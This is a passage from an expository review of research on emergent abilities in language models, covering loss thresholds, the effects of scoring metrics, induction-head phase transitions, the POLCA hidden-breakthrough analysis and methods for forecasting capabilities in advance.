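The most detailed evidence for jumps under soft metrics comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy on the training text, instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved version of each model about every 43 billion training tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

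The twelve tests cover six kinds of task, each in both languages. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four are MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token.

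Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two soft metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The probability of the correct answer also began to improve near the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability, so switching to a soft metric did not reveal hidden progress on either test.

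The metric explanation also does not easily account for the shared threshold. MMLU asks for one choice among four, while GSM8K requires the model to generate a worked solution and a number. A delay caused by scoring should depend on the number of options or the length of the answer, yet scores on both benchmarks began to rise at about the same loss. The multiple-choice format does not explain the delay on MMLU either, because RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that task difficulty explains the difference.

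"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" does not apply soft metrics to its two sets of mathematics problems, where one wrong step can spoil an answer and all-or-nothing scoring is most likely to delay visible improvement. The 28 smaller models also stayed close to chance on all four tests. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes mainly from following three models through training, though it is stronger because the three differ in size and rise above chance at the same loss.

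Researchers plot ability against model size to help predict what a larger model will be able to do, whereas plotting it against loss tests whether models that predict text equally well have the same abilities. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a larger one trained briefly, so an ability that appears at a certain loss does not appear at a fixed model size.

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition does not require a sharp rise. In their own results, scores begin to improve when loss falls below 2.2 and then climb gradually.

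If the amount of training data is fixed, a threshold in loss can be converted into a model size. Setting the scaling law, with its constants a and c and an irreducible loss m, equal to a threshold h gives

threshold size = c × (h − m)^(−1/a)

Suppose that m is 1.7 and a is 0.1. A threshold of 2.2 then corresponds to a size of 1,024c and a threshold of 2.3 to 165c, so an error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the predicted size sixfold. The climb is also much more stretched out when plotted against size, because lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 would take a further 165-fold increase in parameters.

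The flat part of the curve does not show where the threshold lies, so a forecaster needs at least one model that has already crossed it. The forecaster also cannot apply one model family's threshold directly to another, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models are not guaranteed to have further thresholds.

### From log-likelihood to multiple-choice accuracy

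A model's score on a multiple-choice test may be hard to forecast even when the probability of the right answer improves regularly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps that turn that probability into a score. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this paper and the 2023 one.

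The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option among everything it could write. Exponentiating it gives the probability. The evaluator then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. Both accuracy and the Brier score depend on the options' shares.

An invented example with four options shows how information gets lost on the way.

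| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of strongest wrong option | Probability of each other wrong option | Correct option's share | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option rises at every step, but accuracy falls and then recovers because the probability of one wrong option temporarily rises faster. The Brier score worsens and then improves for the same reason. This could also explain some of the falling and rising curves that Wei mentions. If so, those curves would be smooth under log-likelihood.

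The researchers tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to measure how much predictability each step loses. The families included Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes from 111 million to 13 billion. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and training compute.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was log-likelihood. Only about 40% did when the score was the correct answer's share of the total probability of the listed options. Converting these shares to a Brier score made little difference, and converting them to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

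Part of the last drop comes from the measure itself. If a model family gets a question wrong up to some amount of computation and right from then on, its behaviour is regular. But when the family has many models, the rank correlation exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of them. If only the top tenth get the question right, the correlation is 0.52. The drop from 90% to 40% doesn't have this problem, because the scores are still continuous at that stage.

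Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them can compete with the right option. They propose forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. This may be feasible because the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as computation increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether such forecasts would work.

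These results limit how far the digit experiment carries over to language models. In the digit experiment, a network's ordinary accuracy was enough to calculate the all-or-nothing score exactly. A multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong options, so a smooth trend for the right answer is not enough to predict it. The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps but did not restore the lost predictability in these results, so a smoother curve is not always easier to forecast.

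### Claims of phase transitions during training

Researchers sometimes call a sudden change in a model a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to ice. The best-studied case in language models involves induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head uses the first occurrence to raise the probability that "C" comes next. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model's predictions improve with more preceding text by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. This difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

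The measure is a difference between two cross-entropies, so no cutoff can explain the change. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that a single layer could form the mechanism. With this alteration, one-layer models learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models changed earlier in training than they did without it. This is evidence that the internal mechanism caused the improvement, which rescoring outputs could not show. However, the evidence concerns changes over training time, not changes with model size.

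Hong and Hong (2025) make a much weaker claim in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, repeated the training with five random seeds, and generated text at intervals over 600 epochs. They counted a generated word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and several other statistics changed too, while the loss fell smoothly.

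Hong and Hong say they answered the 2023 critique by using continuous measures, but they compute their statistics from a hard label. A word such as "you" counts as correct only if all three characters are right, which is the same rule as exact match. Longer words should therefore appear later even if accuracy per character improves steadily. They also mostly had the model output its most probable character at each point, so a small change in probability could replace one word with another. The metric explanation predicts this pattern of a smooth loss alongside a sudden rise in a strict score.

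Hong and Hong's main statistic has a further problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each window, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. For rare, independent events this ratio is close to 1. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. They interpret these opposite changes as a sign that the model had reorganised.

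A much simpler process would produce the same exchange, one in which each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The exchange requires only that the model write more real words, whether the improvement is sudden or slow.

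The two ratios are also not independent evidence, because the counts in each window always add up to 21. This calculation explains the brief return of the correct words' ratio towards 1 near epoch 240 only if the share of correct words dipped then. One could test for a real transition by tracking the probability the model assigns to each character of "you" in the same contexts throughout training. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied only one model and one small dataset, and that their labels may misclassify some valid words.

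### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss

The overall loss can fall smoothly while parts of it change suddenly, as the network trained on 500 parity problems showed. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes without deciding beforehand which skills to measure. They studied a 9-million-parameter Transformer that adds three-digit numbers and a 40-million-parameter one trained on English Wikipedia.

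Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each token separately and splits each change in that loss among the directions in which the model's weights moved. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most strongly. For each direction, they grouped tokens for which the loss attributed to that direction fell at similar times, assuming that such tokens depend on the same skill.

In the addition model, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. On English text, some groups corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

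POLCA regrouped the tokens for every direction, which gave it more chances to find a nearly pure group. Its success with carrying is still good evidence that the directions correspond to something the model learned. That success is also relevant to GPT-3's arithmetic, because digits that need a carry may improve at a different time from those that don't, while the average edit distance falls steadily.

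The claim that the hidden changes are abrupt is less secure. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But they define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, with no minimum size, so every curve has one, even a nearly straight curve with a little noise. The percentage therefore measures how often the greatest acceleration came late, not how sharp it was. Some of the plotted curves do drop visibly.

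These drops also occur in a component of the loss, and not necessarily in the model's performance. The loss on a group of tokens sums the contributions from all directions, and for these groups the sum stayed smooth. Only the total would show up in use or on a benchmark. The finding supports the idea that smooth learning can consist of separate steps, but it isn't an example of an ability that suddenly appears under a soft metric. The authors also tested only small models and say the method would be expensive to apply to large ones.

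### Forecasts made in advance

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the loss thresholds and the POLCA results among its evidence that metrics do not explain every reported case of emergence. The review also cautions that language-model training differs from the usual grokking experiments in dataset size, strength of weight decay and number of passes through the data. No study has shown that the numerical results of those experiments carry over to language models.

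According to the same review, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning relies on hindsight, as the progress measures for modular addition did. A forecast is a harder test, because the forecaster must choose the quantity and the conversion rule before seeing the result.

One method in the review comes close to such a test for emergent abilities. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. They measured how the point where the ability appears shifts with the amount of extra training data, and used that relationship to predict where it would appear without extra training. Using only small models, they could predict whether the ability would be present in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

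Jones and colleagues (2025) used another method to study behaviours too rare for an ordinary test to detect. They estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times more queries. This method reveals risks that a pass-or-fail test would record as zero, but it forecasts one model's behaviour under heavier use, not the abilities of a larger model.

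For larger models, Snell and colleagues' fourfold range would give developers some warning before the next increase in computation, but it would not have covered the thirteenfold increase in model size over which GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped.
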